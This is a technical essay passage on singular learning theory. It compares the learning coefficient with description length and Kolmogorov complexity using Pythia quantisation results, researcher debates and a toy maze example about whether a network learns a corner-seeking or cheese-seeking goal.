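At a tolerance of ε = 0.001, log₂(1/ε) is about 10. For a regular model with a million weights, λ is 500,000 (λ/d = 1/2), so the rule gives about five bits per weight, or five million bits in all. If λ is only 50,000, the rule gives about half a bit per weight, or 500,000 bits in all.

Half a bit per weight is possible only as an average. In the strip example at ε = 10⁻⁴, the strip is 0.02 wide and 2 long, with an area of 0.04, so the volume condition allows square cells with sides of 0.2, ten times the strip's width. Rounding w1 by 0.1, half the cell's width, would produce an excess loss of 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. A sender who knows the strip's shape can use 6.6 bits for w1 and none for w2, which matches the rule's average of 3.3. Ordinary rounding needs 6.6 bits for each weight. The rule therefore describes what a code adapted to the geometry could achieve,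 and a uniform grid may need many more bits.

### Tests on the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they took checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) from step 2,000 to step 90,000, and left out later ones because the original training runs appeared unstable.

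At each checkpoint they estimated the local learning coefficient by sampling weights near the saved ones. They also rounded the weights to an evenly spaced grid, cutting off extreme values at whatever limit gave the lowest loss, and looked for the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. They chose 0.5 because the loss began to climb steeply around there. This tolerance is generous, because in the usual natural-logarithm units it lets the probability given to the correct next token fall by about 40 per cent on a typical prediction. Other tolerances gave curves of a similar shape.

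Checkpoints with higher estimated coefficients needed finer grids. Over a large part of training, a straight line fitted this relationship closely, accounting for at least 98 per cent of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98). The fits excluded checkpoints outside the straight part of each curve, as well as step 90,000 for the models with 14 million and 70 million weights, where the quantisation algorithm failed. The straight lines fitted less well when the researchers set the grid's limit at the largest weight instead of optimising it.

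The other compression methods gave weaker results:

| Method | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | Replaced weight matrices in selected layers with products of smaller ones | Compressibility mostly fell as the coefficient rose, but levelled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-weight model |
| Relative noise | Added random noise in proportion to each weight | Models with higher coefficients mostly tolerated less noise |
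| Absolute noise | Added noise of the same size to every weight | No simple relationship, probably because the weights change in size during training |
| Pruning | Removed attention heads at random, then retrained for 1,000 steps | Loss curves too irregular to compare with the coefficient |

These results are evidence that the estimates track something about how precisely a network's weights must be set. They are weaker evidence for the coefficient in particular, because for most of the models both the coefficient and the required number of intervals rose steadily during training. Plotting the number of intervals against the training step gives curves of much the same shape, so almost any quantity that grows during training would correlate with the number of intervals.

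The straight lines also don't match the form of the rule. Under the rule, the number of bits is proportional to λ. The number of bits is the logarithm of the number of intervals, so the number of intervals should grow exponentially with λ, but Urdshals and colleagues fitted a straight line to it. An exponential curve looks straight over a short enough range, so the fits are compatible with the rule but don't confirm it.

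The absolute numbers are much further apart. The estimated coefficients are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. With a coefficient of 500 and a tolerance of 0.5, the rule gives 500 bits for the whole network. Any grid that allows each weight more than one value takes at least one bit per weight, or 6.9 billion bits for the largest model. Urdshals and colleagues describe the estimates for large networks as unrealistic, and they compare values only within a single model, with the estimator's settings held fixed.

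Quantisation is a poor way to find a network's shortest description. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, point out that a network with billions of randomly initialised weights that has trained on only a few examples must have a short description, since one could send the recipe for the initial weights and then the examples. Yet its weights are as hard to round as any other network's. In their own code, the receiver repeats the training of a "student" network on text that the student generates. The sender transmits only which samples a better "teacher" network chose for training, and this takes few bits where the two networks already agree. For language models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, the code takes about one bit per weight. Among models with the same loss, larger ones had much shorter codes, whereas the length of a quantised network grows in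 proportion to its size.

### A length relative to a network and its data

These lengths all depend on what the receiver already has. For Qiu and colleagues, this includes the training procedure and the random seed. For Urdshals and colleagues, it is the architecture, so λ log n is the length needed to pick out one distribution from those the network can express, in a code defined by the network. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, consider a receiver who has only a universal machine. Their bound on the message length contains the same λ log n, plus a term for describing the model that is constant in n.

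The learning coefficient also depends on the data distribution. *Simple versus Short* warns that this leaves people without good intuitions about what the coefficient measures, because in networks it no longer corresponds to a count of parameters. Suppose some of the mouse's weights affect only how it responds to cheese outside the corner. If training never includes such mazes, the sender doesn't have to state these weights. Once a few such mazes appear, the sender does have to state them, even though the architecture hasn't changed.

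The learning coefficient is the leading term of a description length, so the two should not be presented as rival measures of simplicity. The coefficient's rival is program length on a universal machine, which is defined without reference to any network. Codes for networks can also be designed to approximate program length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have description-length objectives whose minimisers compress any dataset optimally, up to an additive constant, as the limits on the model's resources increase.

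The two kinds of length also depend differently on the amount of data. In the earlier example with invented numbers, "cheese" took 60 bits more to state than "corner", regardless of the number of mazes. If instead the cheese-seeking solution's learning coefficient is higher by 3, the gap is 30 bits after a thousand samples and 60 after a million. The gap grows because more data justify stating both solutions more precisely, and the added precision takes more bits for the cheese-seeking solution.

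## The learning coefficient and Kolmogorov complexity

If the learning coefficient were just a rescaled program length, people could keep their existing arguments about learned goals and use the coefficient to estimate that length. In 2025 Lucius Bushnaq, an AI interpretability researcher, sketched a proof of something close to this in *Proof idea*. The sketch treats Bayesian learning on a recurrent network, one that feeds its outputs back in as inputs, as Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory. Bushnaq suggested that the learning coefficient would then be roughly a Kolmogorov complexity. Daniel Murfet disagreed in the comments, because the two quantities appear in different places in Bayesian theory.

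### Program length as a prior

Suppose a learner has a countable list of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability and predicts by averaging over them. If the true hypothesis μ has prior probability p, the average gives any data at least p times the probability that μ gives them. For any prior, the learner's total prediction loss therefore exceeds μ's by at most log₂(1/p) bits, however much data arrive. With the prior p = 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, the limit is K(μ) bits, which is the standard result for Solomonoff induction.

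Murfet argues that Kolmogorov complexity appears in this result only because someone put it into the prior. A network's weights vary continuously, so any single setting has probability zero and the learner has to average over a neighbourhood. The bound on the extra loss then grows with the number of samples, n. In a regular model the bound is (d/2) log n plus a constant, and the prior affects only the constant. Focusing on the constant is reasonable there, because d/2 is the same whatever the truth is. In a singular model the learning coefficient λ replaces d/2, and λ depends on the truth. Murfet sees no reason to care mainly about a constant when the growing term also distinguishes simple truths from complicated ones.

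For example, suppose that two solutions, A and B, fit the data equally well. A's program is 20 bits shorter, so the prior makes A about a million times more likely, but B's learning coefficient is lower by 1. If we ignore the other constants, the odds in favour of A after n samples are 2^20/n. The odds are even at 1,048,576 samples, and after a billion samples B is nearly a thousand times more likely.

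If A has an advantage of b bits and B's coefficient is lower by Δλ, the odds are even at n = 2^(b/Δλ), so the result is sensitive to both b and Δλ.

| A's advantage in the prior | B's advantage in λ | Samples at which the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1/2 | 1.1 trillion |
| 20 bits | 1 | 1 million |
| 20 bits | 2 | 1,000 |
| 60 bits | 1 | 1.2 billion billion |
| 1,000 bits | 50 | 1 million |

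Even with a trillion samples, a difference of 1 in λ amounts to only 40 bits. Murfet's argument is therefore decisive for very large n, but for a real network the result also depends on how large the differences in program length are compared with the differences in λ. Murfet and Troiani call the learning coefficient a starting point, and expect some of the lower-order terms to play a significant role when the task is to infer a program.

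Computers store weights with finite precision, so a real network has only finitely many settings, and with enough data the posterior would reflect this. Murfet answered that with much less data the posterior can behave as if the weights were continuous, just as differential equations describe sound in a solid even though the solid is made of atoms. Murfet allowed that the theory of programs might apply more directly to networks trained at very low precision.

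### Program length as a share of weight space

Bushnaq replied that nobody has to put program length into the prior, because a uniform prior already favors functions with short programs. For example, this prior could make all 100-bit strings equally likely as programs, on a machine that ignores whatever follows the end of a program. If a function has a 30-bit program, that program followed by any 70 bits also computes the function. So at least 2^70 of the 2^100 strings compute it, a share of at least 2^(−30).

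Shorter programs could likewise occupy a larger share of a recurrent network's weight space if some of the weights simulated a universal machine and others stored the program. A shorter program would leave more of the storage weights free to take any value.

Bushnaq's construction translated each bit of program into up to f × (4.5 + 2.5s) bits, where f is the number of bits per weight and s is the width of the vector that carries the network's intermediate results. With 8-bit weights and a width of 100, this is about 2,000 bits for each bit of program. Bushnaq considered the construction very inefficient and hoped to reduce the factor in brackets to 1, but had no proof that this was possible. With a factor this large, the bound is little help in determining which of two programs of similar length has the larger share.

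Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* bases all of Solomonoff induction on the share of programs that encode each hypothesis. This share, the chance that a random program encodes the hypothesis, is its prior probability. Hypotheses with short codes automatically get high probability, but a hypothesis can also have high probability without a short code. If 2^40 programs of 100 bits encode it and no shorter ones do, its probability is 2^(−60), the same as for a hypothesis encoded by a single 60-bit program.

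For finite strings on the usual kind of universal machine, a theorem shows that the share of programs that print a string is within a constant factor of 2^(−K), which rules out large gaps of this sort. Lang thinks the theorem probably fails for functions. Its proof needs a procedure that finds the programs with a given result, and no algorithm can check in general whether two programs agree on every input.

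The prior based on shares and the one based on program length nevertheless predict sequences equally well, up to a constant factor. When Bushnaq asked in the comments why the difference should then matter, Lang conceded that it has no practical effect on prediction. It does matter to someone who infers the probability of a particular hypothesis from the length of its shortest program, as people do when they rank candidate goals, because the length gives only a lower limit on the share.

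Murfet objected that f would be infinite for weights that are real numbers. Bushnaq expected that ½ log n, the classical description length of one weight, would then replace f. If storing a program took 1,000 weights, it would add at most 500 to λ. Program length would then affect the term that grows with n as well as the constant. This would again be only an upper limit, because the network might compute the function in a way that gives a lower λ than simulating a machine that runs a program for it. Murfet summed up the likely result as λ ≤ K, leaving out conversion factors, and Bushnaq agreed that describing λ as roughly K had been somewhat misleading.

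A solution can have a very low learning coefficient even when its Kolmogorov complexity is very high. Suppose that a network reads a million-bit program from the digits of a single weight, and that the excess loss is (2^1,000,000 · u)², where u is the weight's distance from its best value. The weights within tolerance ε form an interval of width 2√ε/2^1,000,000. This width is proportional to √ε, as for any other quadratic loss in one weight, so λ is 1/2. The program's length affects only the constant c of the volume law. Because c is so small, a Bayesian learner with any realistic amount of data would almost never choose this solution over one with a short program.

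### Noisy program codes

Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) had already proved an inequality of this kind for Turing machines in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*. A Turing machine follows a table that lists, for each combination of current state and symbol being read, the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. An ordinary program has no learning coefficient, because one can't change its table by an arbitrarily small amount. Clift and colleagues therefore replace each entry with a probability distribution over possible entries, so that ordinary programs become the special case in which every entry is certain. A universal machine runs the resulting noisy code by drawing a new sample each time it looks up an entry.

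With N symbols and M states, the table has NM rows. The three distributions in a row together have N + M adjustable numbers, so the space of noisy codes has NM(N + M) dimensions. The excess loss measures how far a code's final states are from the correct ones.

Suppose a correct program uses only N′ of the symbols and M′ of the states. It never consults the other rows, so these can contain anything without affecting the output. Only the N′M′ rows that it uses can raise the loss, and each adjustable number in them adds at most 1/2 to the coefficient. Hence

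λ ≤ ½(N + M) · N′M′.

Clift and colleagues use the smallest N′M′ of any correct program as their version of Kolmogorov complexity. If the table allows ten symbols and ten states, the space of codes has 2,000 dimensions, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 1,000. A correct program that uses three symbols and two states lowers the upper bound on λ to 60. The universal machine runs only programs that fit within the N symbols and M states, so it is not quite universal, but Murfet and Troiani note that a large enough table can hold any finite set of programs.

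The limit counts every entry in a used row as if it mattered fully, but often it doesn't. One task that Clift and colleagues studied is to accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. With three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states, this gives 30 dimensions and a limit of 15. But they found a 14-dimensional family of codes that all solve the task, which lowers the limit to 8.

Murfet and Troiani later examined one program for this task, running it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. The loss curves in only 4 of the 30 directions. Once the program finds an A, it enters the accepting state and stays there, so what it writes on the tape no longer matters. It does have to stay in that state, and one of the four curved directions corresponds to the entry that keeps it there when it reads an A. The learning coefficient reflects how a program uses its entries, whereas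 program length only counts them. The coefficient can be lower still for programs that correct their own errors.

Clift and colleagues also estimated the coefficients by sampling noisy codes from the posterior. For the task of finding an A, their estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1. For the harder task of checking whether a string has equally many As and Bs, they ranged from 3.9 to 4.4, in a space of 240 dimensions where a regular model would have λ = 120. These estimates are too rough to show whether the harder task, which has a larger table, also has a larger coefficient. In the first task they fell from 8.1 to 3.2 as the maximum length of the strings rose from seven to ten, but the true coefficient can't fall as the maximum length rises, because longer strings only add ways for a code to go wrong. Clift and colleagues say that accurate estimates would need much longer sampling runs.

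In this setting, a short program guarantees a low learning coefficient, but a goal with a longer program can have an even lower one. Suppose the programs for "corner" and "cheese" gave upper limits of 60 and 100. The actual coefficients could still be 50 and 20, and the posterior would then increasingly favour "cheese", despite its longer program. Program lengths alone therefore don't establish which goal has the lower coefficient. That would also require a lower limit on λ, which the theorem doesn't supply.

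### The cost of refining a solution

In the same exchange Murfet connected Kolmogorov complexity with the weights of ordinary networks. Start with weights whose excess loss is below ε₀, and look for weights whose excess loss is below a smaller tolerance ε₁. By the volume law, each halving of the tolerance costs about λ bits, and getting from ε₀ to ε₁ takes log₂(ε₀/ε₁) halvings. This suggests that, if we ignore the multiplicity,

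K(refined weights, given the starting weights) ≤ λ log₂(ε₀/ε₁).

With λ = 10, refining a solution from an excess loss of 0.1 to 0.0001 takes at most about 100 bits.

This figure leaves out the bits needed to locate the starting weights. If the weights with excess loss below 0.1 make up a fraction 2^(−500) of weight space, locating them takes 500 bits, five times as many as the refinement. The coefficient measures how many bits further accuracy takes, so a solution with a low coefficient can still take many bits to locate, like the program in the digits of a single weight.

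Murfet's bound can also be far above the actual complexity. If the best value of a weight is π/4 and the loss around it is quadratic, then λ is 1/2 and the bound grows without limit as ε₁ shrinks, even though one short program can compute π/4 to any accuracy.

### A bound that allows the inputs to change

In December 2025 Bushnaq marked the original sketch as superseded and warned that it contained many mistakes. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves a more limited result and leaves the equivalence between networks and programs as two conjectures. The result does not need singular learning theory's assumption that all samples come from one distribution. This matters for learned goals because the worry is how the mouse will behave when the cheese is somewhere new.

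The learner in this result starts with a uniform prior over a bounded region of weight space and predicts a yes-or-no label for each input. The inputs can come from anywhere, but one fixed rule, possibly a random one, must determine the labels from the inputs. Choose any reference weights w* and any tolerance ε. Now consider all the weights whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε for every possible input and both labels. Let C(w*, ε) be minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of weight space that they occupy. The expected total losses over n inputs, in bits, then satisfy

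learner's loss ≤ loss of w* + C(w*, ε) + nε.

The proof resembles the one for countable hypotheses. The probability the learner gives to the whole sequence of labels is an average over all weight settings. Dropping the terms for settings that don't match w* can only lower it. Each matching setting gives the sequence at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives it, and the matching settings have total prior probability 2^(−C). Taking logarithms gives the bound. The matching settings agree with w* on every input, so the bound holds whichever inputs arrive, even if their distribution changes halfway through.

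If C is 500 bits at a tolerance of 0.001, the learner's total loss over 10,000 inputs is at most 510 bits more than that of w*, or about 0.05 bits per input.

However, the bound limits the total loss, not the loss on each prediction, and it assumes that the learner keeps updating on correct labels. Suppose the mouse has to predict the best move, and w* is a cheese-seeking solution. After many mazes with the cheese in the corner, the posterior odds in favour of corner-seeking might be 2^60 to one. The cheese then moves, and the corner-seeker loses three bits more than the cheese-seeker on each new maze. The odds become even after 20 mazes, and until then the mouse mostly heads for the corner. By that point it has lost about 60 bits, well within the limit of 510. If the designers had stopped updating the network before the cheese moved, the mouse would keep heading for the corner. The bound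 therefore guarantees that a Bayesian learner can recover from a change in the inputs, but not that it has learned the intended goal beforehand.

C is also calculated from a different volume than the V(ε) that defines the learning coefficient. V(ε) includes all weight settings whose average excess loss on the training distribution is small, while C counts only those that match w* everywhere. If w* reproduces the true rule, every setting that counts towards C also counts towards V(ε), so C is at least minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of weight space that V(ε) occupies. Bushnaq's original post reversed this inequality, and a revised copy of *From SLT to AIT* corrects it. C includes the bits needed to specify weights that affect only the mouse's response to cheese outside the corner, even if no training maze tests them.

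Leaving out inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can make C smaller. If a model multiplies its input by a weight before computing a probability, even a tiny change in the weight produces a large change in the log-probabilities when the input is large enough. Without a limit on input size, the matching weights would have no volume and C would be infinite.

Bushnaq leaves open whether C grows like λ′ log₂(1/ε) as the tolerance ε shrinks, with some λ′ in place of λ, and whether sampling could estimate λ′. Such a λ′ would suit arguments about goals better than λ does, since those arguments are about inputs outside the training distribution.

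### Translating between networks and programs

The two conjectures concern how much a learner loses by using the wrong kind of hypothesis. They compare a Bayesian learner that averages over network weights with one that averages over programs of limited length, running time and memory.

According to Conjecture 1, the learner with programs predicts nearly as well as any particular network. Its extra loss would be at most the sum of C(w*, ε), the length of a program that describes the architecture, and small rounding errors. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any precision.

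Conjecture 2 is the converse claim that the learner with network weights predicts nearly as well as any particular program. Its extra loss would be at most the program's length, plus a term for setting up a universal machine inside the network, plus nε. If both conjectures hold, the choice between networks and programs would matter almost as little as the choice between two programming languages.

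Bushnaq thinks Conjecture 2 is false for networks in general. The proof's definition of a network is so broad that it includes families of polynomials, which can't simulate a universal machine. Some architectures can, including recurrent networks and Transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them back. Bushnaq at first expected the conjecture to hold for all of these, but could not prove it for Transformers.

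The unused weights cause the difficulty. On a Turing machine, whatever follows the end of a program has no effect, so it takes no bits to specify. In a network, a weight outside the stored program can still disturb the calculation unless something suppresses its influence for every value it might take. In Bushnaq's attempts, this suppression always meant that each bit of program length took more than one bit to specify. If it took two, a 100-bit program would be guaranteed a share of only 2^(−200), rather than 2^(−100). A better construction might remove this overhead, or the ability to simulate a universal machine may not be enough.

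*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) studies Transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with a fixed number of bits. Among all such networks that compute a function f, the smallest weight norm, suitably scaled, approaches K(f)/log₂ K(f) as K(f) grows, where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program for f. If that program has a million bits, the smallest norm corresponds to about 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest allowed size. Each of these weights can account for about 20 bits of the program because both its position in the network and its value carry information.

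That theorem concerns the best setting of the weights, whereas Conjecture 2 concerns the total volume of all settings that compute f. The paper's preliminary investigation suggests that under common priors, such as a bell-shaped prior on each weight, the full posterior probably doesn't resemble the posterior of Solomonoff induction. A training method that minimised the size of the weights could therefore favour short programs even if a Bayesian posterior over the same network's weights did not.

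## How the measure depends on the architecture and the training data

Murfet's cost of refinement is specific to one network and one set of data. *Patterning* lists the architecture, the data distribution and the prior as the three things that determine the posterior. The learning coefficient can change with each of them, so corner-seeking has no coefficient until someone specifies a network and a distribution of mazes. Describing the same network in different coordinates does not change the learning coefficient.

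### Changes of coordinates

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the right output is the input itself. If the inputs have an average square of one, the excess loss is (ab − 1)². The weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and fit exactly. But the total curvature of the loss (the sum of its second derivatives in a and b) is 4 at the first pair and about 200 at the second. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that such changes to the weights can make the total curvature arbitrarily large or small while the function stays the same. Measuring simplicity by curvature could therefore give the same function very different scores, depending on its weights.

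The learning coefficient is 1/2 at both pairs. If we keep a and replace b with u = ab − 1, the excess loss becomes u², which does not depend on a, as in the strip example. The replacement stretches areas by a factor of a, which is about 1 near the first pair and about 10 near the second. That changes the constant c in the volume law but not the exponent. Lau and colleagues prove the general result the same way. If a change of weights is smooth in both directions, it stretches volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so λ stays the same.

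The change of variables has to be smooth in both directions, or λ may change. For example, a single weight w with excess loss w² has λ = 1/2. Substituting w = u³ makes the excess loss u⁶, which lowers λ to 1/6. Each variable determines the other, but the inverse, u = ∛w, is not smooth because its slope is infinite at zero.

The reason is the prior. If w is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of being within 0.001 of zero. If u is uniformly distributed over the same range, u³ has a 10 per cent chance. Converting the first prior into a prior on u would make values of u near zero very improbable, and λ would still be 1/2. A learner with a uniform prior on u can express exactly the same functions but has a different bias.

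The learning coefficient λ can change with the number of layers in a network. If each of k layers multiplies its input by the same weight u, the network computes uᵏx. The zero function then has a coefficient of 1/(2k), or 1/20 for ten layers, while the function x has a coefficient of 1/2 at every depth. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in polynomial networks with repeated weights, where λ can decrease as layers are added. λ also depends on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear step that each neuron applies. According to the discussion of *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, λ is much lower for linear networks and for activation functions whose power series have few terms.

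### Skalse's polynomial

In 2023 Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, used this dependence to argue that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks do well on new data. The example in Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* is a Bayesian learner with 15 weights that computes

f(x) = θ1x⁴ + θ2θ3x³ + θ4θ5θ6x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15.

The training data consist of the single point (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because the weights around it can move in more directions without changing the function. If so, the learner is biased towards x⁴, even though the constant function is intuitively the simplest.

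Skalse first published the example with the products the other way round, and swapped them after a reader pointed out that the constant came out simplest. Even in the corrected version, x⁴ doesn't have a lower λ.

Suppose first that the excess loss is proportional to the average squared error and that the data contain at least five different inputs, which is enough to determine all five coefficients of the polynomial. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* recalls a theorem that lets us replace the errors at the five inputs with the errors in the five coefficients, because the errors in each set are combinations of those in the other. The excess loss then behaves like a sum of five squares, no two of which share a weight, so λ is the sum of their contributions.

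A coefficient that should be 0 and is a product of k weights contributes 1/2, with multiplicity k. The one coefficient that should be 1 also contributes 1/2, but its multiplicity is 1 because the product acts like a single weight near any solution.

| Function | Weights multiplied in its nonzero coefficient | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 1 | 5/2 | 11 |
| x³ | 2 | 5/2 | 10 |
| x² | 3 | 5/2 | 9 |
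| x | 4 | 5/2 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 5/2 | 7 |

All five functions have the same λ, 5/2. Around each function, the exact fits can vary freely in ten of the fifteen directions, and each of the other five directions adds 1/2 to λ. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) uses a flat space of solutions as an example of the same calculation.

The multiplicity favours x⁴. Its odds against the constant grow like (log n)⁴, so squaring the number of samples multiplies them by 16. This happens because a product of five weights is near zero more often than it is near one. If each weight is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, the product is within 0.01 of zero for 9.6 per cent of settings and within 0.01 of one for only 0.19 per cent. A single weight is equally likely to be near either value. The function x⁴ requires the single weight to be near one and the product of five to be near zero,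 and the constant requires the reverse, so x⁴ is about 51 times as probable. If the data determine the coefficients to within 0.001 instead of 0.01, it is about 122 times as probable.

With Skalse's single data point, λ can't rank the functions. The point determines only the sum of the five coefficients, and a change in θ1 can always offset changes in the others. Every exact fit therefore has λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

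A smaller model illustrates Skalse's point without these difficulties. Let f(x) = ax⁴ + b³, and let the training inputs include 0 and 1. Near x⁴ the excess loss behaves like (a − 1)² + b⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Near the constant 1 it behaves like a² + (b − 1)², so λ = 1. The odds in favour of x⁴ grow like n^(1/3), which is a factor of 100 after a million samples. If the model is a³x⁴ + b instead, the two values of λ swap and the posterior increasingly favours the constant, even though both models express the same functions.

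### What the theory explains

Skalse argues that a Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior over the weights and from the map from weights to functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and a very wide range of maps, so they don't determine which functions a particular network is biased toward. For the same reason, Skalse calls it a type error to say that a function has a low learning coefficient without naming an architecture.

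This describes the theorems fairly but not λ itself, which nobody can calculate without the map. The map reversed the ranking in the two small models. The theory can be used to work out what follows from a given map, but researchers still have to find out what the maps of real networks are like.

In the comments on Skalse's post, Murfet accepted that in some models the intuitively simpler function has the higher λ, but replied that λ isn't meant to measure how complex a function is in itself. One can set up a learner in which it is hard to refine an almost correct version of the zero function and easy to refine an almost correct x², regardless of how long their programs are.

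Murfet then distinguished two puzzles about generalisation. One is how models with far more weights than they seem to need can do well on new data at all, even though the Bayesian information criterion would penalise them heavily. Murfet thought the theory came close to solving this puzzle, subject to doubts about the large-sample limit, the noise condition and the difference between Bayesian learning and ordinary training.

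The other puzzle is why neural networks, out of all such models, do well on the data people actually give them. Murfet said the theory was far from an answer. An answer would have to use a fact specific to neural networks, and few such facts were known at the time: coefficients for some small networks, bounds for some shallow ones, and forthcoming results on linear networks, in which λ stays bounded however many layers they have.

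Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, and that the first puzzle was not very mysterious to a Bayesian anyway. Murfet conceded that popular accounts of the theory had let readers think it had solved the second. Skalse conceded that the polynomial was pathological and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real neural networks. They also agreed that the theory reduces the second puzzle in a useful way. For weights drawn from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is about

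L0 + (λ + ν)/n,

where L0 is roughly the best available loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much predictions vary across the posterior. The remaining question is why all three quantities are low for networks on natural data.

Hoogland offered a reason to expect λ to follow simplicity in networks. If a network approximates a curve with straight pieces and two neighbouring pieces lie on one line, the joint between them can slide along it without changing the function. The simpler function thus gives the weights an extra freedom. Hoogland thought the polynomial lacked such local freedoms and had the same symmetries everywhere. That isn't quite true, since the solutions of θ2θ3 = 0 form two crossing lines, while those of θ2θ3 = 1 don't cross. The crossings give x⁴ its higher multiplicity but leave λ unchanged, so the contrast with networks mostly stands. Skalse agreed that the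 pattern probably holds for neural networks, but noted that it depends on how they parametrise functions.

### Is there an invariance theorem?

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Hoogland compared the architecture to that machine and suggested that only differences in complexity matter. For Kolmogorov complexity, however, changing the machine changes the value by at most a constant, which becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions.

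A bound of that form is useless for λ. In a network with d weights, λ lies between 0 and d/2, so two such networks always agree to within d/2, which is the whole range. In a comment, Hoogland offered a self-described wild conjecture that the coefficients from two model classes stay within fixed bounds of each other after some order-preserving rescaling. Skalse pointed out that this was trivially true because λ is bounded. Hoogland suggested a stricter condition on the rescaling, but neither had a proof of anything stronger.

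The two small models show that architectures can express the same functions but rank them in different orders. The difference in λ between architectures can also grow with the size of the network. For polynomials with 1,000 coefficients, if each coefficient is a single weight, the model is regular and every polynomial has λ = 500. If each coefficient is instead the cube of a weight, a polynomial with ten nonzero coefficients has λ = 10/2 + 990/6 = 170. Only the second architecture favors polynomials with few terms, and it does so very strongly.

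Murfet and Troiani discuss the same problem for their noisy program codes. They doubt that a Turing machine has any single natural geometry, because the geometry depends on how the universal machine runs its code and where errors can enter. Their example is a universal machine that recognises part of a particular program, looks up the result in a built-in table and skips the computation. Any structure in the skipped part then does not affect the geometry around that program's code.

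Building the same table into a machine used to define Kolmogorov complexity would shorten some programs, but by at most about the length of the table, because a program for the original machine could include the table. Murfet and Troiani know of no corresponding bound for the geometry, and say it is unclear what kind of statement one could hope for. Their geometry also depends on how many steps the machine runs. An error in the code can stop a program from halting, so the step limit may matter even if the correct program always finishes well before it.

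The connection between λ and program length should partly hold if the machine changes. Murfet and Troiani expect that, under many ways of making codes continuous, unused parts of a program will still correspond to free directions and so to a lower λ.

A function's complexity also places a general limit on its share of weight space. One reply to Skalse sketches the argument. A function can be fully described by describing the architecture and then adding enough bits to pick out the function, and the larger the function's share of weight space, the fewer bits this takes. If the weights have finite precision and the architecture takes 10,000 bits to describe, a function with a complexity of 15,000 bits can therefore occupy a share of at most about 2^(−5,000). The limit excludes nothing for functions with a complexity below 10,000 bits. It also doesn't guarantee simple functions a large share,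 because a short loop can be very hard to express in a network that passes its input through once. The limit applies to shares of weight space, not to the rate at which V(ε) shrinks.

### Inputs that never occur

For the effect of the data, suppose the mouse's network has just two weights, each between −1 and 1. The weight w1 is its output when the cheese is in the corner, and w2 is its output when the cheese is elsewhere. The right output is zero in both cases. If a fraction p of the training mazes have the cheese elsewhere, the excess loss is

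(1 − p)w1² + p·w2².

When p is positive, both weights matter and λ = 1. Removing the second kind of maze leaves w1², so λ = 1/2.

Removing inputs cannot raise the coefficient of a solution that fits all of them exactly. Each input adds a zero or positive term to the excess loss, so any nearby weights within the tolerance stay within it when an input is removed.

How often an input occurs doesn't affect λ, as long as the solution fits a finite set of inputs exactly. In the example, λ is 1 whether p is a half or one in ten thousand. But p does affect the tolerance at which the second weight starts to matter.

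| Tolerance ε | Share of weights within ε, p = 0 | Share of weights within ε, p = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10% | 10% |
| 10⁻³ | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 0.79% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.32% | 0.079% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 0.0079% |

In the last column, each tenfold tightening of the tolerance at first divides the share by about three, as λ = 1/2 implies, and later by ten, as λ = 1 implies. The change comes at a tolerance of about p. Since n samples correspond to a tolerance of about 1/n, the posterior starts to constrain w2 after roughly 10,000 mazes, when the mouse can expect to have met its first maze with the cheese elsewhere. Estimates of λ from finitely many samples can therefore depend on how common an input is, even when the exact value of λ does not. *Patterning* changes the training data to steer which algorithm a network learns.

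If p is zero, the mouse can do anything when the cheese is outside the corner, and λ stays at 1/2. Suppose w2 = 0 means going to the cheese and w2 = 1 means going to the corner. Both solutions have the same λ, and more data will not change the odds between them.

Program length measures simplicity differently. Consider the goal "go to the cheese, unless the walls are red", when no training maze has red walls. The exception makes the program longer, but it need not raise λ. The exception can still be improbable, because only some of the weight settings that fit the training mazes include it. If one in a thousand does, the exception carries a penalty of about ten bits, which stays the same however much data is added.

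Real networks use the same weights for many inputs, so training on some mazes partly determines what happens in others. Corner-seeking and cheese-seeking can therefore have different values of λ even if the cheese is always in the corner. But the difference can only come from how the network computes its behaviour in the training mazes. λ has no term for what the network would do elsewhere, whereas Bushnaq's bound includes a penalty for every possible input.

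### Predicting a particular training run

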